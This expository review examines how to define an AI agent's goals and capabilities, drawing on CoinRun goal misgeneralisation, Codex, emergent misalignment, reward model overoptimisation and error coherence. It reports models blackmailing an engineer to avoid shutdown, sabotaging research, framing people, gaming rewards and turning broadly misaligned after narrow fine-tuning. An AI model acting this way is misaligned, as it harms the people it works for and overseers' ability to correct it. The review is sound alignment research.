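The same system was trained using an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow and so guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. In a typical run through the permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be. So the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall, and the actor had learned to move right, although only the coin had ever been rewarded.

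Langosco and colleagues also found that agents became much better at going for the coin in the test when it was in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels. Randomising a larger share of levels helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level. These agents could find coins anywhere in a level.

A little variety does not always help this much. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse in a maze game to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained it with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner, and it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

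An agent that ignores coins will still sometimes bump into one, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would do so if the coin were invisible. The agents that had only seen coins at the end hit the coin somewhat more often than this. That might suggest a slight interest in coins, but *CoinRun* (2023), discussing a standard agent's overperformance of 3.63 per cent, considers it plausible that the agent had only learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

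### One question, several answers

Does the CoinRun agent want the coin? These experiments give different answers, depending on the procedure.

| Procedure | What stays fixed | What the agent does | Does it want the coin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the coin without further training | The trained network | Runs to the end | No |
| Train a new network with the coin moved in 2% of levels | Algorithm and reward | Goes for the coin much more often | Much more than before |
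| Train a new network with the coin anywhere in the last fifth | Algorithm and reward | Goes for the coin wherever it is | Yes |
| Continue training on levels with moved coins, but without reward, using a special algorithm | What the network has learned so far | Goes for the coin | Yes |

The last row comes from *CoinRun*, whose algorithm is meant to help an agent extend a concept such as "coin" to new situations.

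Each answer is definite, and anyone with the code can check it. The answers don't contradict each other, because they are about different things. The first is about one finished network, the next two are about what a training procedure produces, and the last is about a network together with an algorithm for extending what it has learned. "The agent" could refer to any of these, and specifying which one is meant resolves most of the disagreement.

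### Abilities that a prompt or light training can bring out

One of the earliest definitions of this kind for language models concerns Codex, a model that OpenAI trained to write programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) looks, in an appendix, for faults that will persist or get worse as models become more capable. Codex had learned to continue text the way similar text usually continues, so it might follow bad code with more bad code even if it could write better code.

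The appendix gives a sufficient condition for misalignment that doesn't require deciding whether Codex has intentions. A model is misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, even though it is capable of producing A and of telling when the user wants A and when they want B. A model counts as capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, fine-tuning it on far less data than its pretraining used, or altering its internals, as long as this draws on abilities the model already has. It also counts as capable if it can do another task known to require the first.

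To apply this, the researchers used 158 programming problems and wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 of them, with errors such as a loop that runs once too often. They gave Codex each problem after three correct solutions to other problems, after three wrong ones, or with no examples. They kept the network fixed and measured how often the new program worked in each case. Codex wrote worse programs after the wrong solutions, and the gap was larger for larger models. Explicitly telling Codex to write correct code anyway helped only a little.

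Codex's results after correct examples showed that it could write better programs. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted was weaker, because the researchers only assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to recognise the instruction. They also considered whether the wrong examples might confuse the model and leave it unable to write good code, which would make the failure one of ability. They thought this unlikely, since the public code that Codex learned from contains many similar mistakes.

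Comparing models of different sizes is useful because it provides some evidence about more capable models without referring to an unlimited one. But the test cannot certify that a model is aligned, since the model might do no harm only because it lacks an ability that its successor will have.

The CoinRun agent probably counts as misaligned under this definition. It can already run, jump and avoid obstacles, and the screen shows where the coin is. If the 2 per cent of levels with moved coins came out of the usual 100,000, then about 2,000 levels accounted for most of the change in the agent's behaviour. This suggests that light fine-tuning would be enough to make the standard agent collect coins. But Langosco and colleagues mixed the moved coins into training from the start, so their experiment doesn't show this directly.

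### What a model would do if it tried

A related definition comes from the philosophy of action, where many philosophers since G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century have held that a person is able to do something if she would do it if she tried. A network may not try to do anything in the ordinary sense, but attempts can be defined by behaviour instead. An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at that task.

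A chess program that finds a brilliant move may have worked it out or memorised the game. To find out which, a tester can shift a pawn so that the move no longer works, and then draw the original position in different colours. If the program is looking for good moves, it will change its move in the first case and keep it in the second. If it repeats the move after the pawn has shifted, it had memorised the move, and its original success isn't evidence of skill.

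On this definition, a model is able to do a task if its attempts reliably succeed under some conditions. The tester keeps the network fixed and varies the prompt and the method of choosing words from the network's predictions. The tester then discards outputs that aren't attempts and measures how often the rest succeed. For a fair comparison between two models, each should be tested under the conditions that suit it best. A prompt that contains the answer doesn't count, because a model that copies the answer is not attempting the task.

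Unlike the Codex definition, the conditional definition treats a fine-tuned network as a new model, so successful fine-tuning is only indirect evidence about the old one. Suppose no prompt can get a model to write programs in an obscure language, but an hour of fine-tuning can. Under the Codex definition, the model was capable all along if the fine-tuning brought out a latent ability, whereas under the conditional definition it acquired an ability that it had only been close to having.

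This account works well for chatbots that have learned to refuse. A chatbot that declines to write an insulting poem can usually still write one, since its attempts would succeed. Its training has mainly changed how often it tries. But if the training worked so well that no prompt ever led to an attempt, it would be strange to insist that the chatbot could write the poem if it tried. Similarly, someone terrified of spiders might succeed in picking one up if she tried, yet be unable to try. One solution is to require that the attempt be possible in practice, which for a language model could mean that it has a reasonable chance of making one.

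The CoinRun agent takes the same path to the end of the level when the coin is moved, so it wasn't trying to get the coin even when it succeeded in training. Its excellent training record is therefore no evidence that it can collect coins in general. The agent doesn't take prompts, so a tester can't ask it to try and has no attempts to score.

### Whether the policy would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, a paper about goals, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

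Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), which affects where it ends up (X), which affects whether it gets some cheese (U). Because of ice, it moves in the chosen direction with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

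pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30.

The test looks for the causes of the mouse's decision rule, and then for the reasons behind them:

1. Change one feature of the world, keep the others fixed, and let the mouse learn about the change. If q falls to 0.1, going right now gives a chance of only 0.30, so the mouse switches to the left. Draw an arrow from q to the mouse's rule. Lowering p to 0.25 also makes the mouse switch, so draw an arrow from p as well.
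2. Remove the effect of the mouse's position on whether it gets the cheese. It now has no reason to care about the ice, and its rule stops responding to p. It was interested in its position only as a means to something else. The cheese is different, because nothing in the example lies beyond it, so there is no further effect to remove.
3. Remove the effect of the mouse's choice on its position. Its rule should now stop responding to q, because choosing differently gains it nothing. This confirms that it had responded to q for the sake of what its choice would achieve.
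4. Keep the arrows that pass both checks, which here leaves only the one from q. The variable at its start, getting the cheese, is what the mouse wants. The variable at its end, going left or right, is what the mouse decides.

The mouse needs retraining because it has to find out that the world has changed. The experimenter can put it in the changed world repeatedly and record its rule once it stops learning. The experimenter changes the consequences of the mouse's actions but not how it learns, and infers its goal from how its rule adapts.

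Kenton and colleagues conclude that a trained network's policy is generally not an agent once it stops learning, but that the policy together with its training process is. They compare the policy to a thermostat. If somebody converted the heater into a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather, but designers who had known about the change would have built a different thermostat. The researchers think that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

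In CoinRun, the frozen network keeps running to the right after the coin has moved, while retraining with moved coins produces a network that goes to them. So the training process is directed at the coin, although the frozen network is not. Defining objectives by retraining is less natural for language models. People don't need retraining when the consequences of their actions change, because somebody can tell them, and a frozen language model may likewise adapt to a change that its prompt describes.

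Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds all the decisions and goals, and no spurious ones, under several assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change. That assumption brings back some of the idealisation that retraining was supposed to avoid. A learning process too weak to find the cheese in its new place looks the same as one that isn't seeking cheese. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure can still detect decisions, but it may also report some that don't exist.

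The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If "gets the cheese" is missing from the list, the test identifies being in a particular position as the mouse's objective. A detailed model of the actor and critic contains two agents, one that acts on the critic's evaluations and one that tries to predict reward accurately, while a coarser model contains only one. This choice can matter in practice, since the trained actor and critic in the CoinRun experiment favoured different things.

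### Closeness to trained policies

Adam Shimi, who was studying what makes a system goal-directed, thought that people too often confuse having a goal with being good at achieving it. For example, the Go-playing program AlphaGo would consistently lose to the stronger program AlphaZero, but it would still be playing to win. His 2020 post *Focus* proposes measuring how much a system is trying to reach a goal, whether or not it succeeds.

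The goal is a set of states G, with a reward of 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere. Pol(G) is the set of policies that reinforcement learning can produce with this reward, including policies from the middle of training. The focus of a policy π on the goal G is then inversely proportional to its distance from that set:

focus(π, G) ∝ 1 / d(π, Pol(G))

The distance d could be the share of states in which two policies choose different actions. The goal and the learning method stay fixed while the amount of training varies. A half-trained Go player counts as fully focused on winning even if it nearly always loses.

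Shimi noticed a problem with small amounts of training. Reinforcement learning can start from any policy, and with no training that policy stays the same, so every policy would belong to Pol(G) and everything would be fully focused on every goal. He suggested requiring enough training to update the estimated value of every state at least once. A commenter pointed out that a Go program that had visited every state individually would be extremely strong, so competence would become a requirement again. But if a program updates its estimates for many states at once, the condition could be too easy to meet. Shimi dropped the condition and had no replacement.

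Another commenter showed that policies can be very similar while their goals differ. In the commenter's example, an agent in a row of 1,000 states can always move to the next state or return to the start. An agent rewarded in state 500 moves forward until it gets there and then returns. An agent rewarded in state 501 makes a different choice only in state 500. Each is therefore almost fully focused on the other's goal. Shimi replied that we may be unable to tell the two goals apart from the agents' behaviour. This is harmless if the two states are much alike, but not if the opponent's tea is in state 501.

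Broad goals are also a problem. A robot that only ever fetches bananas also counts as fully focused on the goal "fetch bananas or win at chess". One reader suggested measuring focus in many environments and taking the lowest score. One environment would have no bananas and a chess position one move from checkmate, where the robot would not try to win. Shimi liked the idea but did not think it solved the problem, because adding states to a goal still never lowers its score. He preferred to give less weight to goals that are easy to satisfy.

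In CoinRun, whether an agent counts as focused on the coin depends heavily on the training environment. If Pol(coin) consists of policies trained on the original levels, it includes the standard agent, which was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for the coin. That agent then counts as *maximally* focused on the coin, even though it runs past it. If Pol(coin) instead consists of policies trained with moved coins, the standard agent is no longer close to them. The reader's proposal to use many environments would deal with this case, whether or not it helps with the bananas example.

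Shimi, Collman and colleagues, in *Toying With Goal-Directedness*, describe the posts in this series as not fully polished, and Shimi himself came to doubt that reinforcement learning was the right tool. But Langosco and colleagues give a probabilistic definition of an agent's goal that is close to his idea. If τ is a record of what the agent did, then

P(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) P(R)

The probability that the agent pursues reward R depends on how plausible R was beforehand and on p(τ | R), the probability that an agent pursuing R would show the observed behaviour τ. They mention the option of setting p(τ | R) to the probability that training on R would produce τ. This would define a goal by retraining, but they consider it intractable.

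They used a simpler formula in a small grid world to compare "agents", which pursue a goal, with "devices", which only react to what is in front of them. One policy kept going to the place where its target used to be, and the method gave a probability of more than 99.9 per cent that it was an agent. The probability was about 7 per cent for another policy, which had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. The method can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, at least in a world where someone can list all the possible goals.

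### Bringing out an ability or adding one

The Codex definition allows fine-tuning on a "much smaller quantity" of data than pretraining, without specifying how much smaller. For a model pretrained on ten trillion words, 1 per cent is 100 billion words, which could teach it a subject it knew nothing about. Even one sentence can add something new, such as a password the model could never have guessed. So no limit on the amount of data, however small, ensures that fine-tuning only brings out what the model had already learned.

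A defender can reply that the content of the data matters more than the amount. If a model sees a hundred chess problems and then solves thousands of very different ones, those hundred can hardly have taught it the skill. Someone could also train a network that lacks the relevant pretraining on the same data. If it learned just as well, the skill came from the data. Similarly, the few CoinRun levels with moved coins may have taught agents to look for the coin, but those levels probably added little to the agents' skill at avoiding monsters, which agents could learn from all the levels.

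Another reply is to measure how much data and computing power it takes to bring out an ability, rather than ask only whether the model has it. A company that publishes a model should care whether a customer can make it write malicious software with an afternoon of fine-tuning or only with a million-dollar training run.

Failing to bring out an ability does not prove that a model lacks it, since somebody may find a better prompt next year. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by defining capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. It similarly treats labels such as "shutdown avoidance" as names for kinds of output, not as evidence of hidden intentions. This makes claims easy to check. It also means that a model counts as more capable under a better protocol even though the model has not changed. That is acceptable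 for reporting results, but anyone deciding whether to release a dangerous model also has to consider the protocols that other people will think of.

### Retraining can change the goal

It is harder to use retraining to identify an agent's goals than its abilities. If someone continued to train the standard CoinRun agent on levels where the coin had been moved, rewarding it for reaching the coin, it would probably learn to do so. This wouldn't show that the coin had been its goal all along, because the same method could probably teach it to avoid coins. Successful retraining shows that an agent can acquire a goal, but the agent may have had a different one before.

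The Codex test largely avoids this mistake. It uses prompts and fine-tuning only to establish what the model can do, then examines what the *original* model does without being pushed towards the right answer. It is less clear whether continued training without reward, as in the last row of the table, avoids the mistake. Removing reward removes the most obvious source of a new goal, but the network still changes, and its new goal may depend on the algorithm's assumptions about coins.

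A system that knew it was in training and cared about the outcome might also behave in ways that influenced what the retraining produced.

A defender can answer that it doesn't matter if retraining changes the agent's goal when the question is what the agent will pursue after training that its developers have already planned. Someone who wants to know about the present network should change the agent's situation instead of retraining the network. The permeable wall did this, and so ruled out one explanation of the agent's behaviour without further training.

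Testing without training is also limited, because an experimenter has to think of the right situation. In another game that Langosco and colleagues studied, agents collected keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest they opened. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. A test with too few keys would not have revealed this behavior.

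### Choosing the procedure

The most serious objection to retraining definitions is that they only move the arbitrariness in "a more capable version of this agent" into the choice of procedure. A comment on *Focus* gives the extreme example of a learning algorithm that produces one particular policy whenever the goal is G, and otherwise learns normally. Under this algorithm, that policy would count as fully focused on G whatever it did, just as a planner that ignores its input makes any behaviour compatible with any reward. Dismissing this algorithm as a cheat is easier than writing a general rule that excludes all algorithms of this kind.

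Reasonable procedures can also give different answers. In the comments, another researcher described modelling agents as searching for plans with limited computing time, rather than as products of reinforcement learning. Such an agent may fail because it is bad at judging which plans are promising, or because it stops searching too soon. Somebody still has to choose whether a better version would have better judgement or more time, just as they would have to choose between giving the chess robot a deeper search or more knowledge.

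Developers can settle the choice by considering the training that they or their customers will actually do. But this doesn't help a philosopher who wants to know what the agent really wants, regardless of what people will do to it.

The choice of procedure also matters little if several give the same result, for instance if agents go for the coin whether it moved in 5 or 20 per cent of the training levels. Agreement is weaker evidence if all the procedures fail to distinguish the same objectives. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. More training with yellow lines would not reveal whether the agent was pursuing colour or shape, whatever the algorithm, because the target would always be both yellow and a line. The experiment also cannot show which choice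 was right, since that depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek yellow things or lines.

When procedures disagree, a defender can still make the claim relative to one of them. A car's range depends on speed and temperature, but it is still useful to know how far the car goes in a standard test, as long as the test conditions are reported with the distance. Similarly, "this agent goes for the coin" leaves out too much. If the claim also states that the coin was moved in 2 per cent of training levels, someone else can reproduce the result and then test again with the coin somewhere new.

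## What experiments show when models are retrained or scaled up

Experiments on language models are more informative than those on CoinRun agents, which are too simple to show how well a test of today's model predicts the behaviour of a retrained or larger one. In some, researchers train a finished model further, and in others they compare models of different sizes.

### Narrow training with broad effects

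In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow dataset of code with security flaws could make it broadly misaligned. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a similar experiment on four models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and two large models from the Chinese Qwen series. The researchers compared each original model with a version fine-tuned on insecure code and another fine-tuned in the same way on secure code. The secure version served as a control, because training on any code might change a model's answers. The researchers asked every version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o grade the answers for alignment. All four models' grades fell after training on insecure code.

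So a model can do well on an alignment test and then do worse after training on something seemingly unrelated. The experiment doesn't show how badly such a model would behave in use, because eight questions are a small sample, the grader was also one of the models under study, and an unpleasant answer is different from a harmful action.

The damage is also uneven, and a fine-tuned model may answer one question badly and another well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that they could partly predict this pattern from activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads. They recorded the activations that the evaluation questions produced in models before the narrow fine-tuning, and used them to predict how aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterward. This is encouraging for forecasting the effects of retraining,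 although learning which activations predict misalignment presumably requires fine-tuning a few models first.

Zhang and colleagues also tried different learning schedules to find a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example. Fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions on the training prompts and the evaluation questions, which suggests that the narrow and broad changes are largely the same.

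It is less clear what that change consists of. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the alignment that earlier training had produced. On this account, the model could already behave badly, and its good test results depended on training that was easily undone. Alternatively, the insecure code may teach the model something new, such as that it is an assistant that harms its users. It was similarly hard to tell whether fine-tuning had brought out an ability or added it. For a company that lets customers fine-tune its model, the distinction matters mainly because the remedies differ. The company could try to make the earlier training more durable if the cause is erosion, or screen what customers upload if the cause is the content of the data.

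### Alignment training that carries over, and training that doesn't

Further training can also improve behaviour far from the training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their main tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could act on its own. In one, the model reads in company emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. Other scenarios gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

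Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of trials, averaged over the three kinds of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues then fine-tuned it on various sets of examples (a token is a word or part of a word):

| Fine-tuning data | Amount | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Good conduct in dilemmas much like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | 30 million tokens | 3% |
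| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The result for the first set is surprising, because every example showed a model declining an opportunity very similar to those in the test. Training a model to copy the right action was evidently not enough. Examples that explained why the action was right worked much better, and in the most efficient data set the model only advised a person and took no action itself. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

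The two approaches that reached 1 per cent are not equally good. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit, in which the model trained on advice did best overall. They found that training on close copies of the test lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour in held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such copies, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include them. So a score of 1 per cent does not show how a model will behave in new situations.

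In the original failure, too, a good measurement did not carry over to a new setting. Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was that Claude 4's alignment training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. That was enough when people mostly used the models to chat, but not once the models could use tools and act. They suspect that where alignment training leaves a gap, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including how AIs behave in science fiction. In support of this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

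If the problem comes from stories, better stories might help. The researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fiction about well-behaved AIs, none of it designed around the test scenarios, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Scores on the dilemmas also improved faster when descriptions of tools were added to harmlessness training, even though the user requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use for any of them.

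The framing of the examples also matters. In one variant, the researchers put an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved answers. These examples reduced misbehaviour more, perhaps because the model learned to behave well even when an instruction encouraged misbehaviour.

What a model learned earlier can also change the effect of later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a "Model Spec", a description of how the model should behave, and then fine-tuned them for alignment. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents described different specifications. A definition of alignment based on retraining therefore has to specify the starting network too.

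### Whether the improvement lasts

Models often receive further training after alignment training. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefit of alignment training survives this by preparing four versions of a small Claude model, three trained on the constitutional documents and one without them. All four then went through reinforcement learning, and the three kept their advantage over the fourth. The researchers concluded that the documents and the reinforcement learning worked well together.

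But this reinforcement learning was itself meant to make the model harmless, so it provides little evidence about what would happen after long training on programming or mathematics, where the reward may favour cheating. The researchers say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to game its reward in environments that encourage it.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less favourable result. Adding documents about misaligned AIs between pretraining and fine-tuning made the model less aligned in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests of chatting and acting, models trained on documents about aligned AIs did not score substantially differently from models trained on documents about misaligned ones. OpenAI describes these results as early. They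 could differ from Anthropic's because of the documents, the models or the later training. Until we know which, it would be rash to assume that another company could get lasting benefits from training on stories.

Anthropic's interpretability team has generally been more pessimistic than *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why*, where training on advice generalised well but training on near-copies of the dilemmas generalised poorly. The successes show that broad improvement is possible, but the researchers had to try many data sets and compare them on tests that resembled none of the training data. They also say they don't fully understand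 why their best methods work, which limits how confidently anyone can predict the next case.

Some fixes carry over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents tested each method in training runs of about half an hour. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The larger models were themselves trained with these methods, so the result is useful to developers but does not show that the larger models would have been aligned without the additional training. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence about scale.

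### A reward that helps at first and then does harm

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an older experiment, reports the most precise results on optimising a flawed objective. It measured how long a language model's answers keep improving when they are optimised against a reward model, a network that stands in for human judges during fine-tuning.

Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and defined its scores as the true scores. They used those scores to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as imperfect stand-ins for the large one. They then optimised answers for a smaller model's score and checked what happened to the true score.

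They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged: it generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the resulting choice of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 5.9. Let d be the square root of the KL. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward R, measured from the starting model's average, follows

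- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants that they fitted to the data separately for each method. Roughly, α describes how fast the answers improve at first and β how strongly the stand-in's errors count against them later.

The true reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, where the reward is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

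d = exp(α/β − 1)

and the reward there is β times d. Beyond the peak the answers get worse even though the stand-in's score is still rising. The whole gain is gone at twice the peak distance for best-of-n, and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2.5, a KL of 6.25, which means using the reward model to pick the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain falls to zero at d = 5, a KL of 25, which takes about 200 billion answers. If the formula holds that far, picking the best of a trillion would give worse answers than not picking at all.

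As n grows without limit, best-of-n sampling approaches the optimal policy for the stand-in reward. Under a limit definition, the reward is therefore not outer aligned, which is correct because optimising it fully would be harmful. But optimising it improves the model up to the peak at 1,400 answers. The limit definition shows that the developer needs to stop somewhere. It doesn't show where, because the result would be the same if the peak were at 10 answers or 10 million.

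Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the result for 60,000. But this extended the KL distance only from about 6 to about 10. Neither formula can be right at every distance. The one for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at the start, as Gao and colleagues note, and both predict losses that grow without limit as KL increases.

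Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and did not find that the larger one was better at exploiting the stand-in's mistakes. The larger model gained less, since its answers were better to begin with, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between the stand-in's score and the true score was also almost the same. This is mildly encouraging, but the comparison covered only two sizes of model, neither of them large by current standards, and the models could only write answers, not interfere with the scoring.

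Independent, normally distributed noise in the stand-in's score cannot explain the decline in true reward. If the score were the true score plus such noise, choosing a higher score would always raise the expected true reward, though by less than the score suggests. Either the noise had some other distribution or the stand-in was wrong in more systematic ways, for example about unusual answers.

### Where to stop

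Later work supports the general shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality, the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results for these methods, although a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. So overoptimisation also occurs in systems that have no explicit reward for somebody to repair.

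Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. In their mathematical model, possible answers have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. The data consist of M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. If the KL may not exceed K, the average gain can't exceed

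σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The bound on K alone holds because a policy close to the original can't be very selective. The bound on M holds because nobody can select for quality among answers the data contain no information about. A developer should therefore increase K only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. Increasing it faster gains nothing in the model and risks fitting the stand-in's errors.

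The ceiling rises very slowly as data is added because it depends on a logarithm. If p = 1, meaning that every answer in the data is relevant to every prompt, the ceiling is about 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and about 5.2σ with 300,000, an increase of 37 per cent for 500 times as much data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law over this range of data, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true reward and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as stand-ins for it. They chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The best true reward grew in line with the square root of log M, which accounted for 99 per cent of the variation for the smallest stand-in, compared with 57 per cent for growth in proportion to M. But log M without the square root fit almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The experiment used a model in place of people,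 and it selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

A developer can't determine a safe stopping point from KL divergence alone. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a comparable improvement, and that a very small but well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially. In their experiments, penalising KL during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the true reward as stopping earlier. A KL budget needs recalibrating whenever the optimisation method changes, and this requires some measure of true quality that the training isn't optimising.

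### Consistent and inconsistent errors

These experiments measure how much harm an imperfect objective does. They don't show whether a more capable model will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by acting erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by giving a model the same task many times and dividing its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

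Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the correct one, and variance, which is how much individual answers differ from that average. They call variance as a share of total error "error-incoherence". A model that always chooses the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question has an incoherence of 0, while one whose answers scatter evenly around the correct result has an incoherence of 1. Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model repeatedly, but Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and varied the random choices involved in generating its answers and, on some tests, the worked examples in the prompt.

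One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, mostly with at least 30 attempts at each. The most consistent result was that models were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned longer and on programming tasks where they took more actions.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues also divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was more incoherent, though about equally accurate. This comparison accounts for difficulty, but not for every property of the question. A long argument can end in more plausible answers than a short one, whoever makes it, so the result may partly reflect which answers can be defended for a given question.

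Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers interpret this as the networks learning the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably.

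Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concluded that advanced AI might more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a goal nobody intended. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* disputes nearly every step from the measurements to that conclusion. It argues, for instance, that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not from a tendency to pursue something else. It also argues that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most experiments, and that readers may confuse the paper's technical sense of "incoherent" with the ordinary one.

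Suppose the correct answer to a question is 0. A small model's answers average 8 with a variance of 36, and a large model's average 1 with a variance of 9. The small model's error is 64 + 36 = 100, so its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 36 per cent. The large model's error is 1 + 9 = 10, so its incoherence is 90 per cent. The large model counts as far more incoherent, although its answers vary less and its total error is a tenth as large.

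The measure also can't distinguish goals from mistakes. If cheating counts as 1 and fair play as 0, the program that cheats in a tenth of its games has an average of 0.1, so its bias² is 0.01, its variance is 0.09 and its incoherence is 90 per cent. The incoherence is the same whether the program cheats by accident or intends to cheat in exactly a tenth of its games.

Hägele and colleagues wanted to know what kind of failures remain as failures become rarer, and for that purpose the share of error due to bias or variance is the right thing to measure. Developers work hard to reduce total error but don't particularly try to change how it divides between the two, so a trend in the division could be informative. A model that consistently schemed towards one bad outcome would show up as biased, but only on tasks where it saw a reason to scheme, and it would see few such reasons in general-knowledge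 questions.

One of the researchers replied to the critique that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues were measuring whether a model's errors are consistent from one attempt to the next, which is different from how many errors it makes. In their revised blog post, they describe the relationship between this consistency and model intelligence as inconsistent, and the result about longer tasks as their most robust.

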